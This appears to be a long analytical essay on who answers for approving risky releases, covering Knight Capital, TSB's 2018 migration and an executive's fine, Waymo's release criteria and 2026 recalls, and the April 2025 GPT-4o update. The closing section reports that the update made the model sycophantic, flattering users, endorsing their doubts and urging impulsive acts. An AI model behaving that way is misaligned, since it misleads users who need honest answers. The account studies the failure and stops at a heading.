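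The SEC charged only the firm, not the chief executive, the eight employees or the technician, and gave no reason for this. It could have charged individuals, as it did in another market access case that it settled in November 2014 with the broker Wedbush Securities and two of its officials (SEC, 2014). ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Fines Wedbush $2.4M in Market Access Case* (2014) reports that the two, Jeffrey Bell and Christina Fillhart, were charged with causing the firm's violations and paid just over $85,000 between them, without admitting or denying the findings. British regulators fined an executive personally over a failed migration at the bank TSB.

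The order does not name the chief executive who signed. Thomas Joyce, who had run the parent group since 2002, resigned as executive chairman in July 2013, two days after the merger with Getco (Los Angeles Times, *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown*, 2013). In February 2014, a trade magazine gave Joyce a lifetime achievement award. *Lifetime Achievement* (Flanagan, 2014) described Joyce as "ultimately accountable" for the company's near-collapse and praised the response to it.

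### Whether the SEC reasoned from hindsight

Two weeks after the settlement, John Allspaw, an engineer who specialises in running large websites, warned other engineers not to treat the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. He argued in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, that the order lists what people failed to do but doesn't explain why they acted as they did. People do what makes sense to them given their goals, their attention and what they know at the time. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the decisive moments and wonder how anyone missed them.

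Allspaw pointed out that engineers everywhere receive automated messages they have learned to ignore, and that they ordinarily respond to trouble after a release by returning to the last working version. He asked what had made the technician confident that the code was on all eight servers, whether the emails had ever arrived before, and what had suggested to the engineers that removing the new code would help. The order does not contain the answers. He also objected to its standards. If "appropriate" controls are those that do not end in an accident, he argued, Knight's controls were appropriate on 31 July, the day before the accident. He also asked whether anyone would have called the firm imprudent if it had lost $1,000.

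He is largely right about the people working that morning. The SEC is right that a simple double-check could have caught the missing server, but the same is true of almost any slip once someone knows where it happened. Later writers have filled gaps in the account themselves. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes the missed server partly to a deployment script that "failed silently", whereas the SEC's order mentions only a technician who did not copy the code. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives recommended controls from the case, including automated rollback. Rolling back spread the fault at Knight, and doing it automatically could have spread it sooner unless something also stopped the flagged orders.

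Public judgments of such decisions also change with the outcome. Allspaw (2019) contrasts Knight, which critics attacked for not halting its trading, with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a technical fault. The New York Times then ran a piece headed "The Bumbling and Irrelevant New York Stock Exchange".

Allspaw's argument is weaker against the SEC's findings about controls, because the standard was older than the accident. JC, a commenter on the 2013 post, pointed out that the rule had called for independent limits on orders two years earlier, precisely because an order router can do so much damage so quickly. Allspaw replied that the rule was far from exact, and that ten trading firms would give ten different answers about what limit was "appropriate". A legal note on Mondaq adds that the SEC had issued no formal guidance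 on the rule before this case. That would be a good defence for a firm that had set its limit too high, but Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block orders automatically. Knight had chosen the $2 million limit on the 33 Account itself, and one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they broke their profit-and-loss limits. Somebody reviewing the controls in July 2012 could have noticed the gap without knowing an accident was coming.

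Varma makes two other objections. The first is that the worst mistakes, in 2003 and 2005, predate the rule. That is correct, but the SEC dates Knight's violation from July 2011, when the rule took effect, and the missing limits were a failing from then on. The second is that code which receives orders only from other code need not check them again, just as a program need not ask for a password at every step. This would be reasonable if the danger lay in the incoming orders. At Knight those orders were fine, but the router multiplied them, and only a check on its output or a limit further on could have caught the error.

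Hindsight probably affected who got caught. Other brokers may have had gaps as bad as Knight's in the summer of 2012 but never lost enough money to prompt a case. After the accident, many firms reviewed their own systems, and at least some concluded they could not have a similar accident, much as Knight's reviewers had concluded in 2011.

The psychologists and safety researchers Allspaw draws on want a fuller investigation, built on the accounts of the people closest to the work. Trading has no counterpart to the independent board that investigates American air crashes, and *Preventing Crashes*, by Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, also looks to aviation. Richard Cook, a researcher on healthcare safety, doubted in a comment on Allspaw's post that even such an investigation would produce an objective account, because experiments show that hindsight bias persists when people have been warned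 about it. But an investigator could at least have asked the eight employees what they examined before signing, and why an inventory seemed enough.

Some such accidents may be unavoidable. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, draw on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm to argue that automated markets combine complex interactions with tight coupling, in which one step follows another with little time to intervene. Sociologists call failures in such systems "normal accidents", because the system's design makes them likely sooner or later. If that is right, a chief executive cannot honestly certify that the software will never malfunction, but the market access rule did not require that. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have halted the trading whatever the cause, and a reviewer could have checked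 for one without knowing about Power Peg.

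## TSB Bank: a board approves a migration and one executive is fined

Over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018, the British retail bank TSB moved its customers, about 5.2 million people, from the computer systems of Lloyds, its former owner, to a new platform. A subsidiary of its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, had built the platform. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not get into their accounts online. They turned to the phone lines and branches, which also had faults and could not handle the demand. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and all 550 branches, and TSB took until December to resolve them. Tech Monitor's *TSB's Slaughter and May Report* puts the cost to the bank at £366 million.

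After Knight Capital's accident, the SEC charged only the firm. British regulators fined TSB, and one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer who had vouched for the supplier. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. Much of what follows comes from its *Final Notices* against TSB (2022) and Abarca (2023). TSB's board also commissioned a review from the law firm Slaughter and May and published the critical 262-page report in 2019.

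### A supplier in the family

When Lloyds spun TSB off in 2014, TSB kept renting Lloyds' systems and could have done so until 2024. Sabadell, which bid for TSB in March 2015, had bought several Spanish banks and moved them to its own platform. It planned to move TSB there too by the end of 2017. Its technology subsidiary, SABIS, would design, build and run a British version of the platform. SABIS had never managed a large group of British suppliers. It would use 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contracts with them.

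The PRA found that TSB never formally assessed whether SABIS could deliver and run the platform. According to Slaughter and May, cited in Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*, TSB did not examine SABIS as it would have an outside company, because both belonged to Sabadell. Abarca, who was responsible for the relationship, had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB in October 2015. The PRA does not suggest that this biased him, but a supplier's former head is an awkward choice to give the board a detached opinion of that supplier.

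TSB first planned to migrate on 5 November 2017, a date it later admitted was based on "very little information". In September it postponed the migration and publicly promised to migrate in early 2018, almost a month before the board had a new plan to approve. The board approved that plan on 24 October. A consultancy had projected from five months of results that user testing would last until the end of February, even with a reduced number of test cases. The new plan included slightly more cases than the consultancy had assumed and started testing later, but scheduled nearly all of them to be finished by Christmas. The PRA found that the plan contained no analysis of why such assumptions were reasonable.

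The plan included 15 principles intended to limit risk. By January 2018, TSB had accepted that an April migration would break three of them. Different kinds of testing would overlap, dress rehearsals would begin before a trial transfer of the data had gone cleanly, and there would be no separate phase for repeating old tests after new code went in. The date also became harder to change, because TSB learned that it had to migrate by June to keep its existing method of calculating its capital requirements, and in February Sabadell told investors that migration would take place on 21 April. The PRA accepts that TSB believed throughout that it would not migrate until it was ready.

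### What the board heard and what it asked

The directors approved the migration in stages. On 10 April they agreed to send Lloyds a formal notice that gave up TSB's fallback option, a copy of the Lloyds platform run by another company. On 18 April they set up a sub-committee that could authorise a team of executives to begin the migration. The sub-committee did so the next day, and the team started on 20 April. On 22 April, when it was already practically impossible to go back, the sub-committee allowed the team to finish and open the new platform to customers.

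At the meeting on 10 April, the directors heard that TSB was not yet ready to recommend migration but expected to be by the 18th. None of the heads of its business areas had signed an attestation that their area was ready. The directors did not ask what this meant so late in the programme. They had a paper, prompted by an earlier question from one of them, showing where the programme had departed from its principles, and they told the executives to assess whether the testing had been adequate overall. The executives said they could not confirm this until 18 April, and the board gave up the fallback without waiting for the answer.

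The executives recommended going ahead in a 972-page memo for the meeting on the 18th. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than 32 hours. Eight of the twelve attestations were complete, and the other four were due later that day, along with the final opinions of the bank's risk and audit teams. Eight "must-have" functions still had to pass their tests or receive a workaround. Five days earlier, the PRA had told TSB that it should provide "a clear articulation of the risks which have been accepted and why" if it proceeded. The directors discussed the PRA's concerns and decided that TSB had addressed them.

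All twelve attestations had the same wording, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. In February, executives had agreed that the IT department would confirm the results of performance testing (whether the system works properly under heavy use) for every business area. The other heads received a two-page summary at 5:19 p.m. on 17 April and relied on it. On performance testing, the twelve attestations therefore gave little more assurance than one would have, much as the eight sub-certifications at Knight all rested on one set of reviews. A consultant had reviewed the attestation system, but nobody seems to have told the board that the review came before the February change.

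The executives had also asked the risk team to end its oversight by 8 April, because its work was distracting people and any new problems it raised would come too late to fix. The team could still comment after that date, but apparently never did. In its opinion of 17 April, the team supported the migration but admitted "limited coverage" of performance testing and some other areas. The PRA found no sign that the directors discussed what this implied.

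Slaughter and May criticised the board for larger omissions. Tech Monitor quotes the firm's finding that the directors never substantively discussed whether to move almost everything in a single weekend. Consultants had written more than 40 reports on parts of the programme, but according to Computer Weekly the board took no independent advice on the project as a whole. IBM, which later helped repair the platform, saw no evidence that TSB had applied rigorous criteria for going live. *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown* (Williams, 2019) quotes the law firm's blunter criticism in its headline.

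The board rejected parts of the report. In its reply, TSB (2019) said that the directors had relied on a large amount of objective evidence, including nine successful rehearsals and early transfers, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers. It said that none of this evidence had suggested customers would suffer as they did.

Slaughter and May counted 4,424 open defects when the platform went live, and TSB counted 4,396. But TSB said that only 98 of them were relevant to the migration, and the law firm replied that TSB had reached this figure by wrongly excluding several major categories. A director might have voted differently depending on which of the two figures, 98 or 4,424, they heard, and could not have resolved the disagreement without knowing what the IT staff counted as relevant.

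### The supplier's letter

Shortly before the migration, TSB asked SABIS for assurance that the platform would perform as agreed. On 4 April SABIS asked the four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. Three had done so by the next day, when SABIS sent Abarca early test results and wrote of the remaining tests that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". SABIS also told him that the three subcontractors were confident and predicted that the fourth would agree, which it did on 10 April. TSB did not receive the subcontractors' own statements at the time, all but one of which included caveats about unfinished work.

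SABIS finished the remaining tests on 17 April, but Abarca did not ask it for an updated letter. In his attestation, dated the same day, he wrote that SABIS had confirmed it "will have performed its obligations" by the time of the migration, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS's letter was in an online store of evidence but not in the board's papers.

The directors were therefore relying on Abarca's opinion of a prediction by SABIS, which rested partly on predictions by its subcontractors. Everyone in this chain may have been sincere, but Hardwig requires the chain to end with somebody who has the evidence. Some of that evidence did not exist yet when SABIS wrote its letter.

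Both Abarca and the board had reasons to be wary. In October 2017, the chief risk officer warned the directors in a report that TSB still did not understand the risks in SABIS's services, including those from subcontractors. In February 2018, SABIS had not finished its system for managing suppliers and asked to borrow an experienced person from TSB to complete "the basics" in time.

TSB had another warning from the services it moved early, such as cash machines and the mobile app. In its reply to Slaughter and May, the board cited their successful performance, but the PRA recorded problems with every one of these transfers. In October 2017 a group of executives including Abarca reported that some incidents came from faults that testing had missed, such as configuration errors. TSB expected the platform to mature and did not reassess SABIS.

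### Testing one data centre out of two

Configuration errors also caused much of the trouble in April. The platform ran in two data centres, which were meant to be identical and share the work, so that either could take over if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy load, which would have put cash machines out of service for three or four hours because some services were already live. On 28 February its testing forum considered testing only one centre but decided to test both anyway. TSB later accepted a counter-proposal from SABIS to test only one. The people who agreed to this did not take it back to the forum, document it or report it to a more senior committee.

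They reasoned that if one centre could handle the expected traffic, two could handle it easily. This is a good argument about capacity, but the fault lay in how the centres worked together, so no amount of traffic through a single centre could have exposed it. After a customer logged in through one centre, a badly configured load balancer (a device that distributes traffic) would sometimes send the next request to the other, where the customer was not logged in. The customer would then see a message that the session had expired.

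The full 65-page test report mentioned that the tests had used only one data centre, but gave this as a reason to expect better performance once both were running. The two-page summary did not mention it, and neither document described it as a risk. The PRA concluded only that TSB lost a chance to find some of the errors. Slaughter and May thought testing only one centre made it impossible to find them before launch.

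Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, blamed the supplier, SABIS. Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes him as saying that, if the findings were right, SABIS had "rolled the dice" and the decision had been "kept from me and the rest of the TSB board". According to the PRA, TSB's own IT staff had agreed to the change and did not report it because they saw no risk in it, so the board could have been unaware of it without anyone hiding it. The chair of the committee that ran the migration told regulators that any material difference between test and live conditions should have gone to a committee. Such a rule is useful because staff can follow it even when they see no danger, but here they did not follow it.

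### The duty to take "reasonable steps"

The PRA could hold Abarca personally responsible because of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to British banks since March 2016. A bank must record what each senior manager is responsible for, and must assign certain duties, including compliance with the rules on outsourcing, to named people. The Bank of England says the regime aims to make individual decision-makers more accountable. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. Regulators can fine a manager who did too little to prevent a failure there, but the failure alone does not put the manager in breach.

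Abarca's recorded responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. He also managed the relationship with SABIS, though he shared the wider duty on outsourcing with another senior manager. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's operations unstable.

The PRA found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. He did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the problems with the early transfers. He and his staff did not obtain enough assurance that SABIS and its critical subcontractors had finished their preparations, or that SABIS was managing those subcontractors well. He also relied too heavily on SABIS's letter, without investigating or challenging it. The PRA did not find him dishonest or reckless, and did not criticise him over the data-centre test in its notice.

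The PRA said his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post. The notice does not list what a reasonable chief information officer would have done, but much of it follows from the findings. Such a person would have asked SABIS to state what it had completed, rather than what it expected to complete, and would have asked again after the last tests. They would have checked whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' claims or merely forwarded them. They would not have assumed that the subcontractors were ready because their contracts met the PRA's rules. The law firm Freshfields likewise reads the notice as implying that he should have investigated further and challenged SABIS, especially after the earlier problems.

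It is less clear that these steps would have prevented the failure. By the evening of 17 April, SABIS could have given Abarca a letter truthfully saying that it had finished the outstanding tests, but the data centres would still have been badly configured. Asking which live conditions the tests had left out would have been more useful. A formal reassessment of SABIS in late 2017 might also have helped, since its testing had already missed configuration errors once.

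The PRA set the fine at 15% of Abarca's income for the tax year before the migration, or £116,600, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. TSB had settled in December 2022 and paid the PRA £18.9 million. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks treat their customers, fined it another £29.75 million in its *Final Notice* (2022). The Bank of England says the two fines would have totalled £69.5 million without the discount for settling. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

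### Did it help to name one executive?

Supporters of the regime can argue that people ask harder questions when they know in advance that they will be held responsible. At Knight, nine people signed and apparently none of them asked about the router. An executive in Abarca's position today knows that a supplier's letter will not satisfy the PRA, and law firms are telling their clients so. That probably makes it harder for executives to rely on such letters, although legal advice is only weak evidence of how they behave.

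But the regime was already in force at TSB. Abarca had known for two years that he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and he still accepted the letter. The threat may have seemed remote because nobody had yet paid a penalty of this kind. Personal liability can also encourage executives to collect signed assurances as protection, even if they contain little information. The PRA's decision makes such assurances less protective, which may be its most useful effect.

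Others will think Abarca was fined for a decision that a board, a dozen executives and several companies made together. The directors approved the plan in October, gave up the fallback and voted to proceed. SABIS proposed the weaker test, and its subcontractors configured the equipment. The notice against Abarca does not name the other executives or the directors, or explain why he was singled out. In its notice against the bank, the PRA also warned firms not to rely on a single person for the expertise needed to oversee a supplier. TSB's board had depended on Abarca in much this way.

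The objection is strongest against anyone who treats Abarca's fine as settling who was to blame for the migration. The PRA's case against him concerned only his supervision of one supplier, which was clearly his task, and the evidence for that case is strong. The PRA held the bank responsible for the poor planning and for the board's failure to challenge it. TSB, and ultimately its owner Sabadell, which also owned SABIS, bore the cost of the larger fine for those failures, and the directors who had voted did not have to pay it. Theories of collective responsibility address how far blame for a joint decision can be divided in this way.

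### Few cases and a lighter regime

Regulators have seldom used this part of the regime. Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023) identifies the action against Abarca as the first of its kind, seven years after the rules took effect. There may be few cases because the duty works as a deterrent, or because such cases are hard to prove. Either way, executives had few decisions from which to learn what "reasonable" requires.

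The government and regulators are now cutting the regime back. In July 2025 they opened three parallel consultations. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports that earlier industry feedback had shown a widespread wish to streamline the rules without losing their benefits. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists the first changes, made in April 2026, which include measures on "other overall responsibility", the category of senior manager to which Abarca belonged. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* describes a shared ambition to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust, which will also require new legislation.

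A second set of proposals followed on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the regulators would remove the requirement for firms to formally certify these staff, who rank below senior managers, as fit for their jobs. The FCA estimates this would save firms £229.9 million a year. For some senior managers, firms would notify the FCA of an appointment instead of seeking its approval first. Lawyers warn in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that this could let unsuitable people in. Approval checks would probably not have stopped Abarca's appointment, since he had no disciplinary record and had already run a bank's technology.

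## Waymo: approving the release of a driver that learned from data

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has to approve its product again whenever it updates safety-relevant software, enters a new kind of area or adopts a new vehicle, whereas TSB's board had only one migration to approve. The product is the Waymo Driver, the sensors and software that drive the car with nobody at the wheel. It relies heavily on AI models trained on data, including to predict what other road users will do, as Jones (2025) describes in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*. Engineers therefore cannot work out from the code alone how the car will behave at a junction that is new to it.

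Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) calls the driver "constantly learning", but each approval covers only one configuration, for specified places and conditions. The standard for approval is "absence of unreasonable risk", an industry term that allows for some residual risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all at Waymo, describes the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a release meets that standard, and who applies them.

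### The twelve criteria

Three criteria deal with engineering. For system safety, analysts list the ways parts could fail, fall short or invite misuse. They estimate each one's likelihood and worst plausible harm, then add safeguards where the risk exceeds a target. For cybersecurity, staff weigh the feasibility of an attack against the damage it would cause. For verification and validation, experts write requirements and attach a measurable test to each. The evidence for all three is mostly a record of finished analyses and passed tests. If a requirement has not passed its test, someone has to assess the danger.

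Another six concern driving, and their evidence comes from simulation, closed courses and public roads:

- *Collision avoidance testing* puts the software into conflicts that another road user starts. Waymo compares the result with a benchmark such as a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, and each group of scenarios has a minimum passing score.
- *Predicted collision risk* compares expected crash rates with those of human drivers.
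- *Impeded progress* covers cars that stop where they should not, or that staff have to retrieve.
- *Rules of the road compliance* turns traffic laws into testable requirements. Engineers then estimate how often the car breaks them per mile, or obeys them per encounter.
- *Vulnerable road users interactions* gathers whatever the other tests revealed about pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.
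- *High severity assessment* looks for situations that could badly injure someone.

The remaining three concern problems Waymo knows about. Staff grade software bugs by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, even if nobody was hurt. Any risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "Escalated Issue", which has a deadline and which somebody must review and approve. A field safety team monitors the cars in service and can suspend some or all of them. Waymo includes the number of open issues, which the Nimrod's signatories overlooked, in the evidence.

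### Whether one failure blocks a release

Senior staff at Waymo weigh the twelve results together and make a qualitative judgement rather than adding them into a score, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet reduce such different risks to one number. No criterion formally outranks the others, and failing one does not automatically block a release. Good results on the others can in principle outweigh the failure, and the published guidelines set no limit on how large a shortfall they can outweigh. But a single event can block a deployment or restrict one already under way, and both have happened.

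This flexibility is reasonable in part because new measures are often crude, and Waymo usually tries them out for information before using them in release decisions. A strict rule based on a bad measure could delay safe software or encourage engineers to satisfy the measure at the expense of safety. But a judgement is easier to bend than a rule when a launch date is near, and TSB bent even its written principles. Waymo's main protection is that it sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, so insiders can at least see when a result misses one. The paper omits the targets, so outsiders can't check the results against them.

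### From the test teams to the Safety Board

Each method has an owner, a specialist who writes a report on the release and presents it to the more senior groups. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approves the targets beforehand, then makes the decision and is accountable for it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the board as executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. Neither paper identifies one person who must answer for the decision, as a duty holder now does for a British military aircraft.

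The board also decides how the release will happen. It can exclude driving in dense fog, start with a few cars, cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage between cities. If staff fear that a release could cause one serious crash every 5 million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes to 0.1 while they find out whether they are right.

Someone who objects to a release can raise the objection in several ways. A method owner can put it in the report and the presentation, and senior leaders can question the specialists directly instead of relying on the committee's summary. Anyone at Waymo can submit a safety concern, and engineers on call around the clock can restrict all or part of the fleet. These reports and Escalated Issues record people's concerns in writing. But neither paper mentions a vote, a veto or a formal record of dissent, so a later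 investigator might find the concerns without learning who opposed the release.

Waymo also has people assigned to challenge its reasoning. A team independent of those who run the approval process writes the safety case, which argues that the process works, and another reviewer checks the case for bias. That reviewer is close to the second person Tim Kelly finds missing from many safety cases, but is also internal to Waymo.

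### How many miles a comparison needs

Predicted collision risk is the easiest criterion to track with numbers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Based on its benchmark, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing a serious injury or death over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about three, or 95% fewer, regardless of who was at fault. The 95% confidence interval around that count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so even its upper end is far below 58.

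The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. The weighting matters because the human rate of serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and only 0.10 in Phoenix. A driving record that looks excellent compared with San Francisco's rate could look mediocre compared with Phoenix's.

A newcomer with no serious crashes would need far fewer miles than Waymo has driven to show that it beats this benchmark. As with the hospital cart, if the true rate is *r* such crashes per million miles, the chance of driving *m* million miles without one is *e*^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*r*.

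| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Miles needed with no such crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 14 million |
| Death alone | 0.011–0.014 | included in the row above | 210–270 million |

The death rate for human drivers comes from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) and covers the whole United States, including freeways and country roads, so the last row is only a rough guide. A single death would raise the requirement to between 340 and 430 million miles. Counting more frequent crashes instead doesn't solve the problem, because minor crashes are weak evidence about the risk of death. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

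A bigger difficulty for the Safety Board is that earlier releases drove all these miles. Waymo's record is about one serious crash per 90 million miles. To show with the same confidence that a new release was no worse, Waymo would have to drive it 271 million miles without a serious crash. Quartz (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million miles up to March, which suggests that the fleet covers about 50 million a quarter. Driving the required distance would take well over a year, and the public would be sharing the road with the new software throughout.

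Before a release, engineers therefore rely heavily on simulation. They replay recorded drives with the new software in control, model how everyone else on the road would have responded, and count the collisions. This produces many more events to study than real crashes do, but it depends on guesses about what a pedestrian or cyclist would have done. For the worst accidents, the high severity assessment relies mostly on a list of foreseeable situations in which someone could be seriously hurt, rather than on a collision rate. Staff test the software in these situations and track how often they discover a new one. If they keep finding new ones, the list is probably incomplete, and good average performance gives little assurance that the software will avoid the worst accidents.

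Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside group, has since reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars did 4% worse than people, on a small sample.

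Together these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on city streets. But Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, where most of its trouble in 2026 happened.

### What happened after approval

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to Police1's *Waymo expands routes to include highways in some cities* (2025). Favarò and colleagues had used this kind of expansion as an example of a change that needs extra readiness reviews. In April and May 2026, there were 13 reported incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused its freeway routes in May and filed a recall in June. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reports that the cars were to stay off freeways until they had new software.

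The cars later returned to California's freeways, and in November three of them entered a construction closure on Highway 101. Another appeared to try to get past police officers who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) amended Waymo's permit to bar it from the state's freeways. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a spokesman cites an "imminent hazard to public safety" and notes that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Highway 101, but it then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too. Later that month it issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. They covered all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

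A fix for how Waymo's cars respond to school buses also apparently fell short. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company finished installing corrective software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. A software recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, which can be delivered to the cars as an update. On 6 November 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the fix.

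Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions with the buses' passengers or anyone else, so these incidents did not affect its crash rate. Only a measure such as the share of encounters in which the cars obeyed the rules could reveal the problem before a child was hurt. This is a good argument for having many criteria, and also an argument against letting a good crash rate offset a failure to obey the rules.

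Other warnings came in 2026. In April a car with nobody inside detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed and drove on, which led to a recall in May. Federal investigators are also examining a January incident in which a car struck a child near a school, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

### Withdrawing part of an approval

Waymo changed its approvals when the evidence changed. An approval specifies where the cars may drive, so the company could take them off freeways and leave them on city streets, where their record was much better. It did this before the recall in May and June. In November the state acted first, and Waymo extended the restriction to the rest of the country.

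The process seems weaker at deciding when a problem is over. Incidents like these are far more common than deaths, so even a short trial can provide useful evidence about a fix. Waymo had 13 in two months, so it should have expected about three in any two weeks of similar driving. Two weeks without one would have been fairly good evidence that new software had reduced the rate, though not that it had eliminated the problem. Waymo could gather some of that evidence in simulation or with trained staff at the wheel. But its published guidelines include no separate test that a fix must pass before the board restores a service. California now has such a test, at least in outline, because its ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates to the DMV that its corrective action is effective.

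### Judging its own evidence

Apart from what regulators impose, Waymo chooses the criteria, sets the targets, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. Executives responsible for the product sit on the board that approves it. Waymo's judgements may still be right, and the independent crash study suggests that the most important one is. But a company that wanted to launch early could follow the same published process with less demanding targets, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference until crash data accumulated.

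Outsiders also depend on Waymo for much of the evidence. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not the miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage and its competitors do not, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. To do this, the researchers had to judge which of the reported crashes a person would have told the police about. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks eventually, but think they must first agree on which measures to use.

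Approving a release is harder for the makers of general AI models. Waymo can divide crashes by miles and compare the result with decades of human driving. Nobody keeps a similar count of how often human advisers, programmers or office workers cause harm, and the harm from a chatbot's bad answer may leave no visible evidence. Waymo can also keep its cars out of fog and off freeways while it gathers evidence, whereas a company that releases a general model has much less control over how people use it.

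## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: where testers' findings go

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

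Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed before the launch that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is the fullest account of what happened to their doubts. In it, OpenAI is frank about the mistake but gives no test scores, does not say how many testers had doubts, and does not name anyone who approved the launch.

### How OpenAI tested the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, the model writes answers, and engineers score them with a set of reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers often test many small changes separately before combining them into one candidate for launch.

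The candidate then goes through several kinds of test. In offline evaluations, engineers run it on prepared sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality. These evaluations are easy to repeat but measure only what somebody thought to include. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

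Experienced model designers also spend a lot of time talking to each candidate to judge whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Staff call these sessions "vibe checks" and use them to catch what automated tests miss.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users and on questions about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its few tests for deception mainly to track progress. It reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and expected this update to be fairly subtle.

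The last step is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model while others keep the old one. The company compares how often each group gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which answers people prefer when they see two side by side, and how much each group uses the product.

The offline results for the April update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update despite the good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and a week later called this the wrong decision.

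### Why the good numbers were weak evidence

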